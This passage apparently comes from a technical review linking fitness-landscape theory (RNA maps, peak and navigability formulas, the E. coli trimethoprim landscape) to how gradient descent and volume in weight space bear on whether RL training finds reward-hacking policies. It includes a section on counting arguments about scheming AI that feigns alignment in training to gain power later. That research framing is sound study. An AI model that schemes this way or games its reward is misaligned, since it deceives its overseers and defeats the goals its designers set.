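They then simulated evolving populations to see whether evolution takes these paths. With random fitness and frequent mutation, about 30% of the runs that gave a definite answer at length 20 reached the target without the population's main shape losing fitness. At length 40, almost none did. When fitness instead measured resemblance to the target, all runs with a definite answer succeeded, though more runs hit the time limit at greater lengths. A path nearly always existed in both cases, so high navigability is weak evidence that evolution will reach the target.

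### The chance that a component is a peak

In *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) turned these simulations into formulas. They treated each neutral component as a single point and linked two if a single mutation leads from one to the other.

Take a component with evolvability e, meaning that it borders on e other phenotypes. It is a peak if its own phenotype is fitter than all e of them. Since every phenotype draws its fitness independently from the same distribution, each of the e + 1 phenotypes is equally likely to be the fittest. Therefore

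P(peak) = 1/(e + 1)

A component that borders 3 phenotypes is a peak with probability 1/4, and one that borders 99 is a peak with probability 1/100. A component's size and robustness affect this probability only because larger and more robust components tend to border more phenotypes. The component of 460 million RNA sequences described earlier borders 8,638 shapes, so its chance of being a peak is about one in 8,600. If each 20-letter sequence instead had its own random fitness, its chance of being a peak would be one in 61, because it has 60 neighbours.

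Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of peaks:

expected peaks = Σ 1/(eᵢ + 1)

The sum runs over all components. The formula holds even though neighbouring components cannot both be peaks, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent.

A landscape with ten peaks of one sequence each is very different from one with ten peaks of a thousand sequences each. Srivastava, Louis and Martin therefore define ruggedness as the share of all sequences that lie on a peak. If component i contains nᵢ sequences and there are M sequences in total,

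expected ruggedness = (1/M) Σ nᵢ/(eᵢ + 1)

Suppose a map has 10,000 sequences. Four hundred small components contain 5 sequences each and border on 3 phenotypes each, while eight large components contain 1,000 sequences each and border on 99 phenotypes each. The expected number of peaks is 400/4 + 8/100, or about 100, but the expected ruggedness is only 5.8% because nearly all of those peaks are small. If the large components also bordered on just 3 phenotypes each, the expected number of peaks would barely change, from 100 to 102, but the expected ruggedness would rise to 25%. A population starting from a random sequence would then be about four times as likely to be stuck from the outset.

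The formulas closely matched the simulated averages across nine maps, with a thousand random fitness assignments for each. Two of the maps were artificial, with components of the same sizes but different evolvabilities. The one with lower evolvability had more peaks and was more rugged. The protein-folding maps had many peaks but little ruggedness, because components that bordered no other working phenotype averaged two sequences or fewer.

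### Why well-connected peaks are high

A component that borders on many phenotypes is rarely a peak, but when it is one, it is usually a high one. Let fitness be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A component with fitness F beats any one neighbouring phenotype with probability F, so it beats all e of them with probability F^e. Dividing by the overall chance of being a peak gives the distribution of fitness among peaks, whose density is (e + 1)F^e. The average height of a peak is then

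(e + 1)/(e + 2)

This is 0.80 for e = 3 and about 0.99 for e = 99. About 66% of peaks with e = 3 have a fitness below 0.9, compared with about one in 38,000 peaks with e = 99.

Both kinds of component have an average fitness of 0.5 before selecting for peaks, so evolvability itself doesn't make a phenotype fitter here. Well-connected peaks are higher on average because a well-connected component must be fitter than more neighbours to be a peak. The distribution of fitness affects the size of this difference but not its direction. With an exponential distribution of average 1, which has no upper limit, the average peak height is about 2.1 for poorly connected components and 5.2 for well-connected ones.

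Large components tend to have high evolvability, so large peaks of low fitness are rare in these maps. Srivastava, Louis and Martin also simulated adaptive walks, in which a single genotype repeatedly moves to an equally fit or fitter neighbour. The walks ended on low peaks less often than the number of low peaks would suggest. The low peaks may be harder to enter because they have fewer connections, or because they are small and so less likely to be found first (the arrival of the frequent). But walks favour higher peaks even when every sequence has its own random fitness and the same number of neighbours, so we can't tell from these simulations how much of the effect comes from the map.

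### How many connections a path needs

Navigability is harder to calculate than ruggedness because it depends on whole paths. Srivastava, Louis and Martin derive an upper limit on navigability for a simplified map with n phenotypes. Each phenotype has one component, and any two components border each other with the same probability, e/(n − 1).

Consider a path of k steps to the fittest phenotype. It passes through k − 1 intermediate phenotypes, chosen from the n − 2 that are neither start nor target. Only one ordering of them has rising fitness, so there is one candidate path for each choice. All k steps must be possible, which has probability (e/(n − 1))^k. The start must also be less fit than every intermediate. Among these k phenotypes, each is equally likely to be the least fit, so the probability is 1/k. The expected number of paths with k steps is therefore about

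C(n − 2, k − 1) × (e/(n − 1))^k × 1/k

where C(n − 2, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the intermediates. Adding over all lengths gives

expected paths ≈ [(1 + e/(n − 1))^(n − 1) − 1]/(n − 1)

When n is much larger than e², the expected number of paths is close to (exp(e) − 1)/n, where exp is the exponential function. The probability that at least one path exists can't exceed this expected number. With 10,000 phenotypes and e = 3, the expected number is about 0.002, so navigability is at most about 0.2%.

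With e = 99, the expected number of paths exceeds 10³⁸, but this doesn't prove that the map is navigable, because a few fitness assignments could have enormous numbers of paths while most have none. The formula can rule out navigability but can't establish it, except when every component borders every other, so that a single step always leads to the target.

For a large map, navigability can exceed a chosen level δ only if e is at least about ln(δn). With δ = 0.1, this minimum is about 7 for 10,000 phenotypes and about 21 for ten billion, so the required number of connections grows slowly with the number of phenotypes. In the researchers' comparison, the two maps clearly below the limit did have low navigability.

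The peak formulas need fewer assumptions than the navigability limit. They assume that each genotype has one phenotype, that each phenotype's fitness is drawn independently, and that no two phenotypes have the same fitness. They allow components of any size, connected in any way. The navigability limit also assumes that each phenotype has one component, that all components have roughly the same number of connections, placed at random, and that paths are short compared with the number of phenotypes. Real maps violate the assumption of random placement because components are more likely to border others nearby in sequence space. Real RNA also violates the assumption of one phenotype per genotype because a molecule can move between several shapes.

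Some researchers define navigability by the outcomes of walks. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares RNA maps built on ten rules for which letters pair, and measures the share of simulated walks that reach the highest fitness. On average, more than 80% did so under natural pairing and two of the alternatives. This share depends both on whether a path exists and on whether a walk takes it.

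### A measured landscape with many peaks

Assuming random fitness simplifies the mathematics, and experiments can show whether real landscapes behave similarly. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine letters of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* that codes for an enzyme targeted by the antibiotic trimethoprim. Nine letters allow 262,144 variants, and the researchers measured the fitness of 99.7% of them by growing the bacteria with the drug and counting each variant before and after.

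About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that did not work. The researchers removed variants with no working neighbour and analysed the largest remaining connected set, which had 135,178 variants. It contained 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random landscape would have. Of these, 408 were less fit than the unedited gene, and 74 were high peaks with at least a hundred times its resistance to the drug.

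Most simulated populations reached a high peak, whereas Wright's worry would suggest that most get stuck on the low ones. In a million simulated adaptive walks from random variants, 76.5% reached a high peak, after fewer than six mutations on average. In simulations of whole populations with competing mutants, 73.1% did. A typical variant had about 1,200 shortest accessible paths to high peaks and only about two to low ones.

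The basin of a peak is the set of variants from which an accessible path leads to it. A typical high peak had a basin containing 69% of the variants, while a typical low peak had a basin of 28 variants. The large basins overlap so much that nearly half of all variants had paths to all 74 high peaks. This made it hard to predict where a walk would end. A thousand walks from the same variant typically ended on about 30 high peaks, and the most common endpoint accounted for about 36% of the walks.

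Papkou and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a small segment of one gene. Their analysis also excludes nearly half of the 262,144 possible variants, mostly those surrounded by variants that don't work, so the 76.5% does not apply to a starting point chosen from the full set.

Papkou and colleagues linked the success of the walks to the large basins of the high peaks. Later work has disputed this explanation more than the measurement. According to Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, a 2025 study by Li and Zhang found that higher peaks have larger basins in many kinds of landscape, including some where walks often fail to reach the higher ones. Oros and Krug calculated that, for long sequences with four letters, the average basin contains about 53% of all sequences even when every sequence has its own random fitness. Large basins are therefore common and can't by themselves explain why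 walks succeed.

Basins overlap so much because a variant needs only one path to a peak to belong to its basin. A variant with one path to a high peak and a thousand to low ones still belongs to the high peak's basin. In one model, allowing more letters at each position increased the number of accessible paths to the highest peak but lowered the share of accessible paths that ended there.

Other measured landscapes are harder to climb. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* examines three proteins that control gene activity. Only a minority of simulated walks reached high peaks, though this was almost three times as many as on landscapes with the same values randomly shuffled. The result for one enzyme therefore does not establish that rugged landscapes are usually easy to climb.

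### Paths that are too long to finish

Even on a landscape with a single peak, a population that never gets stuck may need an impractical number of steps to reach the top. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev studied this possibility using computational complexity theory, which describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, used the NK model, a standard way to generate rugged landscapes. A genotype has N positions, and each contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own letter and the letters at K other positions. He proved that when K is 2 or more, there are landscapes and starting points from which every path of rising fitness to any local peak, not just the highest, is exponentially long. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, no evolutionary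 process can quickly find a local peak on all such landscapes, even if it sometimes loses fitness.

He also showed that a short path to a peak doesn't guarantee that a population will reach it quickly. On some landscapes with one peak and n positions, a path of fewer than n steps leads to the peak from every starting point. A population that takes fitter mutations as they arise can still follow a far longer route, whose expected length grows faster than any power of n, because many of those mutations lead away from the short path.

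A 2019 paper by Kaznatcheev extends the result to greedy walks, which always move to the fittest neighbour. These are the most similar to gradient ascent of the walks biologists study. The result therefore suggests that choosing the steepest direction doesn't by itself guarantee a quick climb. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues recount his example of a landscape with 120 positions, on which a population gaining one mutation per second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak.

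Kaznatcheev constructed these landscapes as worst cases, and nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. Some kinds of landscape are provably easy. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) considers a network that links two positions whenever a change at one can turn a helpful mutation at the other into a harmful one. If the network is a tree, with no closed loops, any series of improving steps reaches a local peak quickly. Still, the worst cases mean that having only one peak, or a short rising path, does not limit how long training can take.

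### From fitness to reward

To apply the peak formula to a neural network, researchers would need to measure e, which requires deciding what counts as one phenotype. A policy is a set of action probabilities, and most small changes to the weights alter those probabilities slightly. One option is to treat two networks as having the same policy if they prefer the same action in every situation on a fixed list. A shorter list would merge more policies and make the components larger, so e would depend partly on the list. It would also depend on how far apart two weight settings can be and still count as neighbours.

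Researchers would then have to find the components. They could measure a component's size as the share of randomly drawn weight settings that fall in it, but sampling doesn't show which settings are connected. Two networks with the same policy may belong to the same component or to different ones, and failing to find a route between them doesn't prove that none exists. The list of neighbouring policies would probably be incomplete too. Schaper and Louis's list of neighbouring shapes was incomplete even after their longest simulation. Missing neighbours make the measured e too low and the estimated chance of a peak too high.

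Even with perfect measurements, reward would violate the assumption that fitness is random and independent, so that one policy's reward gives no information about its neighbour's. Similar policies take many of the same actions and pass through many of the same situations, so they tend to earn similar rewards. The formula also assumes that no two phenotypes have equal fitness, but in the boat race thousands of policies share the maximum reward.

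In the RNA simulations, rewarding resemblance to the target made success far more likely. Similarity between neighbours may have made climbing easier, but Srivastava, Louis and Martin caution that this kind of fitness also creates many ties, which could themselves open paths. It may therefore not be safe to treat random fitness as a worst case.

Two models show that correlation between the fitness of neighbouring genotypes can make accessible paths more or less likely. In the first, fitness is random except for a steady upward slope towards one chosen sequence, and even a slight slope makes an accessible path to that sequence very likely. The second is the NK model with small K, where neighbours also have similar fitness and there are relatively few peaks. For long sequences, however, accessible paths between distant genotypes almost disappear, making this landscape less accessible than a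 completely random one. This happens because conflicts within a few small groups of positions block the paths, whatever letters the other positions hold. A proxy reward could resemble either model, and measuring how similar neighbouring policies' rewards are would not be enough to tell which. Researchers would need to follow the reward along whole routes from the starting policy to the hack.

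## How much weight space a function occupies, and whether gradient descent follows it

A neural network's weights determine the function it computes, much as an RNA sequence determines a shape. Researchers have drawn weights at random to measure how often each function appears, then checked whether training finds functions in similar proportions. If training does, the frequency of a reward-hacking policy would be evidence about whether training reaches it, as frequency is for RNA shapes.

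Nearly all of this work concerns supervised learning from random starting weights, in which training adjusts a network until its answers match the correct answers, called labels, for a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning on a language model, however, has no fixed answers and starts from a model that already has many abilities.

### Drawing weights at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of a network's weights. Their method is similar to that of the RNA studies described earlier, which Louis also worked on. They draw the weights from a simple random distribution, record the function the network computes, and repeat.

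To make counting possible, the experiment used a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns an output to each one, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and could compute almost all of them.

If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. In samples of up to ten billion weight settings, some functions came up again and again. The frequency of the function ranked r closely followed

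P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

By this formula, the most common function has a frequency of about 1.1% and the millionth about one in 89 million. Frequencies span about 39 orders of magnitude from the most common function to the rarest. Ten billion samples can confirm the formula over only about the first eight, and the rest is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

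The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers and measured how well the string compresses with the Lempel–Ziv method. The string for a function that always answers 0 compresses to almost nothing, while a string of coin flips barely compresses. All the common functions had low complexity by this measure, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

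### Why simple functions take up more space

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can compute it in general, so in practice researchers use an approximation K(x), such as compressed length. If the inputs are drawn at random, the frequency of an output x satisfies

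P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. With a = 1, an output that takes 20 more bits to describe has a ceiling about a million times lower. The result requires that the map itself is simple to describe and that many inputs give the same output. RNA folding meets these conditions, and the formula predicts its behaviour well.

The formula sets only an upper limit on how common a function can be. Common functions must therefore be simple, but the limit also allows simple functions to be rare, although randomly drawn outputs usually lie close to it. A reward hack that takes one sentence to describe may therefore occupy little of parameter space. The formula also does not prove that any particular map favours some outputs over others, only what form such a bias takes if there is one.

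Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a more concrete reason why functions that a small network can compute occupy so much of a large network's weight space. Suppose a network with w units per layer can do a task. It can be placed inside a network with W units per layer if the extra units have biases (constants added to a unit's input) so negative that those units always output zero. The weights on the connections leaving the extra units then have no effect and can take any value. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, about 99% of the weights between two hidden layers are free, and the others have to stay within small intervals. A function that needs more units leaves fewer weights free and so occupies less space. Constrained letters have the same effect in Manrubia and Cuesta's RNA model.

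Madhow and Wang use this construction to prove that random guessing can produce networks that work on new data. They draw a network of width W and depth D uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d explains the data, the drawn network's error rate on new examples is usually at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and some constants. The bound is proportional to w and d, so the guarantee is strongest when a small network can explain the data. They call random drawing the "dumbest possible" learning rule and acknowledge that nobody could run it on such networks. Their proof does not cover gradient descent.

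### Whether training finds functions in the same proportions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested gradient descent directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. They compared two probabilities for each function f, given a training set S.

One is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, arrives at f. The other is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it gets every training example right. In Bayesian statistics this is a posterior probability:

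P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits all of S, and 0 otherwise

Here P(f) is the frequency of f and P(S) is the total frequency of all the functions that fit S. If only three functions fit S, with frequencies of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, their posterior probabilities are about 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%. Training data eliminate the functions that don't fit but leave the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining functions unchanged.

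In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They defined a function by the network's answers on 100 other images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, about 10³⁰. They repeated the training up to a million times from new random weights, stopped each run when the network first classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

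The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the outcomes under both methods. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. More than half of the 10³⁰ functions get between 47 and 53 of the images wrong, so a method that treated all functions alike would do no better than guessing.

Similar agreement held for several variants of SGD, for networks designed for images and text, and for datasets of clothing pictures, film reviews and radar measurements. The agreement was weaker in some of these cases, and more training data strengthened it.

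The result has three limitations. First, Mingard and colleagues couldn't keep drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, a formula for the outputs of random networks that becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. The most common kind of training loss required a further approximation. Second, they defined functions by only 50 or 100 test inputs, so two networks that count as the same function may disagree on other inputs. Third, a million runs can't measure the probability of a function that SGD finds once in a billion runs, and Mingard and colleagues say they can only conjecture that the agreement extends to such functions. This third limitation matters for reward hacking because designers may care about a harmful policy even if training rarely produces it.

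### When the agreement weakens

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by comparing the set of weights that compute a function with the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at that function. The two sets need not be equal in size, and the optimiser's settings affect the basins. But if the sets of weights that compute different functions differ in size by dozens of orders of magnitude, other influences are unlikely to reverse the ranking. They compare this with the arrival of the frequent in RNA, where the search also stops at the first success.

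If this explanation is right, the agreement should weaken when the functions' frequencies are more even, and it did. Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels, so that no simple function could fit them all. SGD got 13.4% of the test images wrong, against 5.8% for random sampling. Functions that appeared under both methods made up 99.3% of the random-sampling outcomes but only 24.3% of the SGD outcomes. SGD therefore found nearly all the functions that were common under random sampling, but about three-quarters of its runs ended at functions that random sampling never produced.

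Optimiser settings had smaller effects even with clean labels. With one variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Taking larger steps reversed part of this increase.

So volume is a useful guide to which policy gradient descent will find when one policy is trillions of times as common as another, but a poor guide when they differ by a factor of five. To use volume to predict whether training will find a reward hack, researchers would need at least a rough estimate of that ratio.

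A correlation between frequency and training outcomes could also have a hidden common cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, addressed this by varying the strength of a network's bias towards simple functions. They returned to the seven-input problem with a ten-layer network of S-shaped tanh units. Drawing such a network's initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. They trained narrow-start and wide-start networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. The wide-start networks did much worse when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

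The wide-start network still strongly favoured simple functions, the simplest of which were about 10²⁵ times as common as the average function. This wasn't enough to make a simple function a likely outcome, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a frequency near 2^(−K), the growth and the decline cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If each instead has a frequency near 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

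The total frequency of all reward hacks matters, including the many that differ only in irrelevant details, so comparing one hack with one intended policy can mislead.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues then predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the chance that it fits m random training examples is about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. They multiplied this chance by the frequency of each level of complexity in random networks:

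P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

where ε(K) is the error of the most accurate functions with complexity K. The prediction used nothing about SGD, yet it captured the main trends for both kinds of network and for several target functions. This matters because wider starting weights also change the gradients, which could have hurt training for reasons unrelated to volume. The successful prediction suggests that volume explains most of the difference here.

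### Guessing until a network fits

For very small training sets, researchers can skip the Gaussian process and draw random weights directly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess-and-check, which draws weights uniformly at random until a network gets every training example right. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained with SGD. They concluded that a network can generalise to examples it has not seen without relying on gradient descent.

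Guessing takes so many tries that the method is practical only for tiny problems. A random yes-or-no function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in about four billion. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the match between guess-and-check and SGD to a poor choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When each weight started anywhere between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. When the weights started at the smaller scale that practitioners normally use, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's hardly changed.

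Large starting weights make the network's outputs large. By the time the network classifies all 16 images correctly, its outputs are already very confident, so the loss and its gradient are small and learning almost stops. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged, so the scale of the weights has no effect on how often each function comes up in guess-and-check. But it has a large effect on which function SGD finds.

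Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, after shrinking the distribution of weights to the usual scale. These networks already classified all 16 training images correctly, but further training improved almost all of them on new images. So SGD moves towards the networks that do best on new images, even though they occupy a small volume of weight space among those that fit the training images.

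This result conflicts less with Mingard and colleagues' findings than it seems to. They used 10,000 images and found closer agreement with more data, so a large gap at 16 images is not surprising. Even so, we can't dismiss a hack just because it takes up little of the space of high-scoring policies, since SGD can be consistently biased toward a small region.

Varying network size also separates the effect of SGD from that of the architecture. As Peleg and Hein widened the networks, SGD's results improved while guess-and-check's stayed about the same, so they credit the improvement to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check's results worse and SGD's either worse or no better, which they attribute to the architecture. Their narrowest network did much better on new images when they trained it on 400 images than when they used a small training set. That network therefore has weights that generalise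 well, but SGD does not reach them from the small set.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, where the product of several weight matrices has to match the data. The authors prove that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, by contrast, width made little difference to guess-and-check and depth made it worse. The effect of network size on volume therefore depends on the type of model, and results from small classifiers may not carry over to large policies.

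### A starting point that leads to poor solutions

All these comparisons average over random starting weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, asked whether different starting weights could lead SGD to a network that fits the training data perfectly but does poorly on new data.

Starting training at such a network would prove nothing, so they built their starting weights from the training images alone, without the correct labels and therefore without knowing the loss that SGD would later minimise. SGD moved from those weights to poor solutions, whereas separate runs from ordinary random starts tend to generalise about equally well.

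The poor solutions occupy the same share of parameter space in both cases, because the starting point of training does not affect which function each set of weights computes. It changes only the probability that training finds those solutions.

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from the weights produced by pretraining on text. Nobody chose these weights to cause reward hacking, and they need not resemble the starting weights that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas constructed. But they aren't random either, so the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found for random starting weights doesn't automatically apply to them.

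### Rare solutions that algorithms find

In a much simpler model, mathematicians have proved that an efficient algorithm can end up at solutions that random sampling would almost never produce. A perceptron is a network with a single unit. In the symmetric binary perceptron, each of its N weights is either +1 or −1, and the problem supplies M patterns, each a list of N random numbers. The weights solve the problem if, for every pattern ξ,

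|w₁ξ₁ + … + w_Nξ_N| ≤ κ√N

With 100 weights and κ = 1, every weighted sum has to lie between −10 and 10. The problem gets harder as κ shrinks or as the number of patterns per weight, α = M/N, grows.

Almost all solutions to the symmetric binary perceptron are isolated. A typical solution differs from every other solution in a large number of weights, so flipping a few weights never produces another one. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares such a landscape to a golf course, where a ball can roll almost anywhere without falling into a hole. Random-walk methods designed to sample from a fixed distribution get stuck in this landscape. Yet several simple learning algorithms find solutions to binary perceptrons quickly.

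Efficient algorithms for the binary perceptron seem to succeed by finding unusual solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that when α is low, there is a connected cluster of solutions that stretches almost all the way across the space but contains a vanishing share of all solutions. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster with high probability. Sampling solutions uniformly would almost always return an isolated one.

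Some versions of the problem remain hard despite the clusters. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) shows that if κ is small enough for a given α, the solutions have an overlap gap, meaning roughly that any two solutions are either close together or far apart. This rules out a wide class of efficient algorithms. The known algorithms also fail when α is too large, which *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2024) treats as a possible sign of a sharp boundary between easy and hard problems.

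A search that changes a few weights at a time can move through a cluster of solutions because each one is near others. Isolated solutions are far more common, but no nearby solutions lead to them. Frequency alone also did not determine whether an accessible path existed in the maps that Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert shuffled.

The perceptron example uses random data and weights that can take only two values, and the algorithm of Abbe and colleagues is not gradient descent. The example proves that volume can be a poor guide to what training finds, but it doesn't show that this happens often in ordinary networks. In the MNIST experiment, training most often found the functions with the largest volumes. It is unknown whether the same holds for reward-hacking policies, and finding out would require checking how these policies connect to the surrounding weight space as well as measuring their volume.

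### Counting arguments about misaligned policies

Volume has also come up in a dispute over whether advanced AI systems will scheme, meaning that they pretend to share their designers' aims during training while planning to gain power and pursue other ends. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument that schemers could have a wide variety of goals, while a model that doesn't scheme must have goals of a narrower kind. If many more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, perhaps training is likely to produce a schemer. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form of the argument, which is that when a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

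Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no evidence favouring any of them. They also doubt that an AI system has countable inner goals separate from its behaviour.

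In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Salisbury raised the same kind of objection to evolution.

Some commenters accepted part of the criticism. One agreed that a strict counting argument, which spreads probability evenly over goals, is very weak, but considered a looser version somewhat stronger, if still weak evidence. The looser argument is only that there are many ways for a model to scheme and score well, so scheming deserves serious attention unless something in training works against it.

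Another objected that engineers had already spent years finding methods that avoid overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new data. On this view, the success of today's networks doesn't show that a counting argument for overfitting would have been unreasonable before that work, and nobody has yet done the same work to avoid scheming.

Guess-and-check partly answers that objection. It uses no training method, yet in Peleg and Hein's experiment it got 82.8% of new images right, where a coin flip would get about 50%. Much of the resistance to overfitting therefore comes from the network's architecture, not from later improvements to training. But people chose the architecture too, and the wide-start tanh networks generalise poorly, so someone still has to check that a given network favours the right kind of function.

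The measurements rule out giving every function equal weight. If every function had equal weight, a network trained on MNIST would get about half of the 100 test images wrong, but real networks get about two wrong. The measurements don't show that scheming or reward hacking is rare. A counting argument that weighted policies by measured frequency, instead of counting each one equally, would avoid Belrose and Pope's main objection, but none of these experiments measured the frequency of a scheming policy. A schemer would also behave like an honest model throughout training, so researchers would need a list of situations in which the two act differently before they could count them separately.

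Simplicity does not guarantee good behaviour either. One commenter gave the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. "Go to the right" fits that training as well as "get the coin" does, and is at least as simple. A preference for simple functions may rule out most strange goals but leave a few plausible wrong ones.

In the supervised experiments, every function compared gets all the training labels right, so the outcome depends on their volumes. The boat race is similar, because dithering and sailing laps both earn 50 points. The relative volumes of the two kinds of policy could help explain why both algorithms dithered, although Leike and colleagues did not measure them. But a hack often earns more proxy reward than the intended behaviour, which is another difference between reward hacking and overfitting. In that case, if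 training found the maximum reward, it would exclude the intended policy however much weight space that policy occupied. If training stopped short of the maximum, the outcome would depend on how the volume of policies changes as the reward rises and on which episodes the agent produced during training.

For a language model, the relevant measure is the volume a policy occupies near the pretrained weights, where reinforcement learning starts, rather than its share of the whole parameter space. Almost any random setting of the weights produces gibberish, so honest and reward-hacking policies both have negligible shares of the whole space, but a policy that is rare there can be common near the pretrained weights. Researchers describe these nearby volumes with local measures such as solution density and the local learning coefficient.

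## The neighbourhood of a trained policy, and the order in which policies appear

Two measures describe the weight settings close to an existing model. The local learning coefficient indicates how much the weights can change around a solution without making it much worse. Solution density is the share of small random changes to the weights that improve the model's score.

### How fast the volume shrinks

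Take a network whose weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, and choose a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. This volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use the rate of shrinkage to measure how complex the solution is. In the simplest case,

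V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss within the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, and dividing ε by 10,000 also divides the area by 10,000. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss settings form a cross along the two axes. Their area shrinks roughly as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, and the same change in ε divides the area by only about ten.

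If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. If it depends on only k of the weights and rises quadratically in those, λ is k/2, however many other weights the network has. The free weights in Madhow and Wang's construction are the outgoing weights of switched-off units, so they add nothing to λ. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. With λ = 30, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

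A solution with a lower λ is certain to occupy more volume than one with a higher λ only when the tolerance is small enough. At larger tolerances the order can reverse, because volume also depends on the constant c, which can differ even between solutions with the same λ.

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead run a noisy form of gradient descent with a penalty that keeps it close to the solution. They record the average loss along the way and compute

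estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution)

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n. (All logarithms here are natural.) A solution whose loss barely rises when the weights move gets a low estimate. In tests on an image classifier, larger training steps and smaller batches both gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. Most of these networks had a training loss near zero, so the coefficient picked up differences that the loss did not.

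The definition assumes the network is at a local minimum, which may not be true partway through training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids this assumption by measuring the volume of weights that leave the network's outputs nearly unchanged, whatever its loss.

### Trading reward against complexity

Sumio Watanabe showed how the learning coefficient affects Bayesian learning, in which each new example shifts probability among the possible weight settings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the regret G, the gap between the highest average reward any policy can earn and a given policy's average reward. After n episodes, each weight setting's probability is proportional to its initial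 probability times e^(−nG), with G estimated from the episodes.

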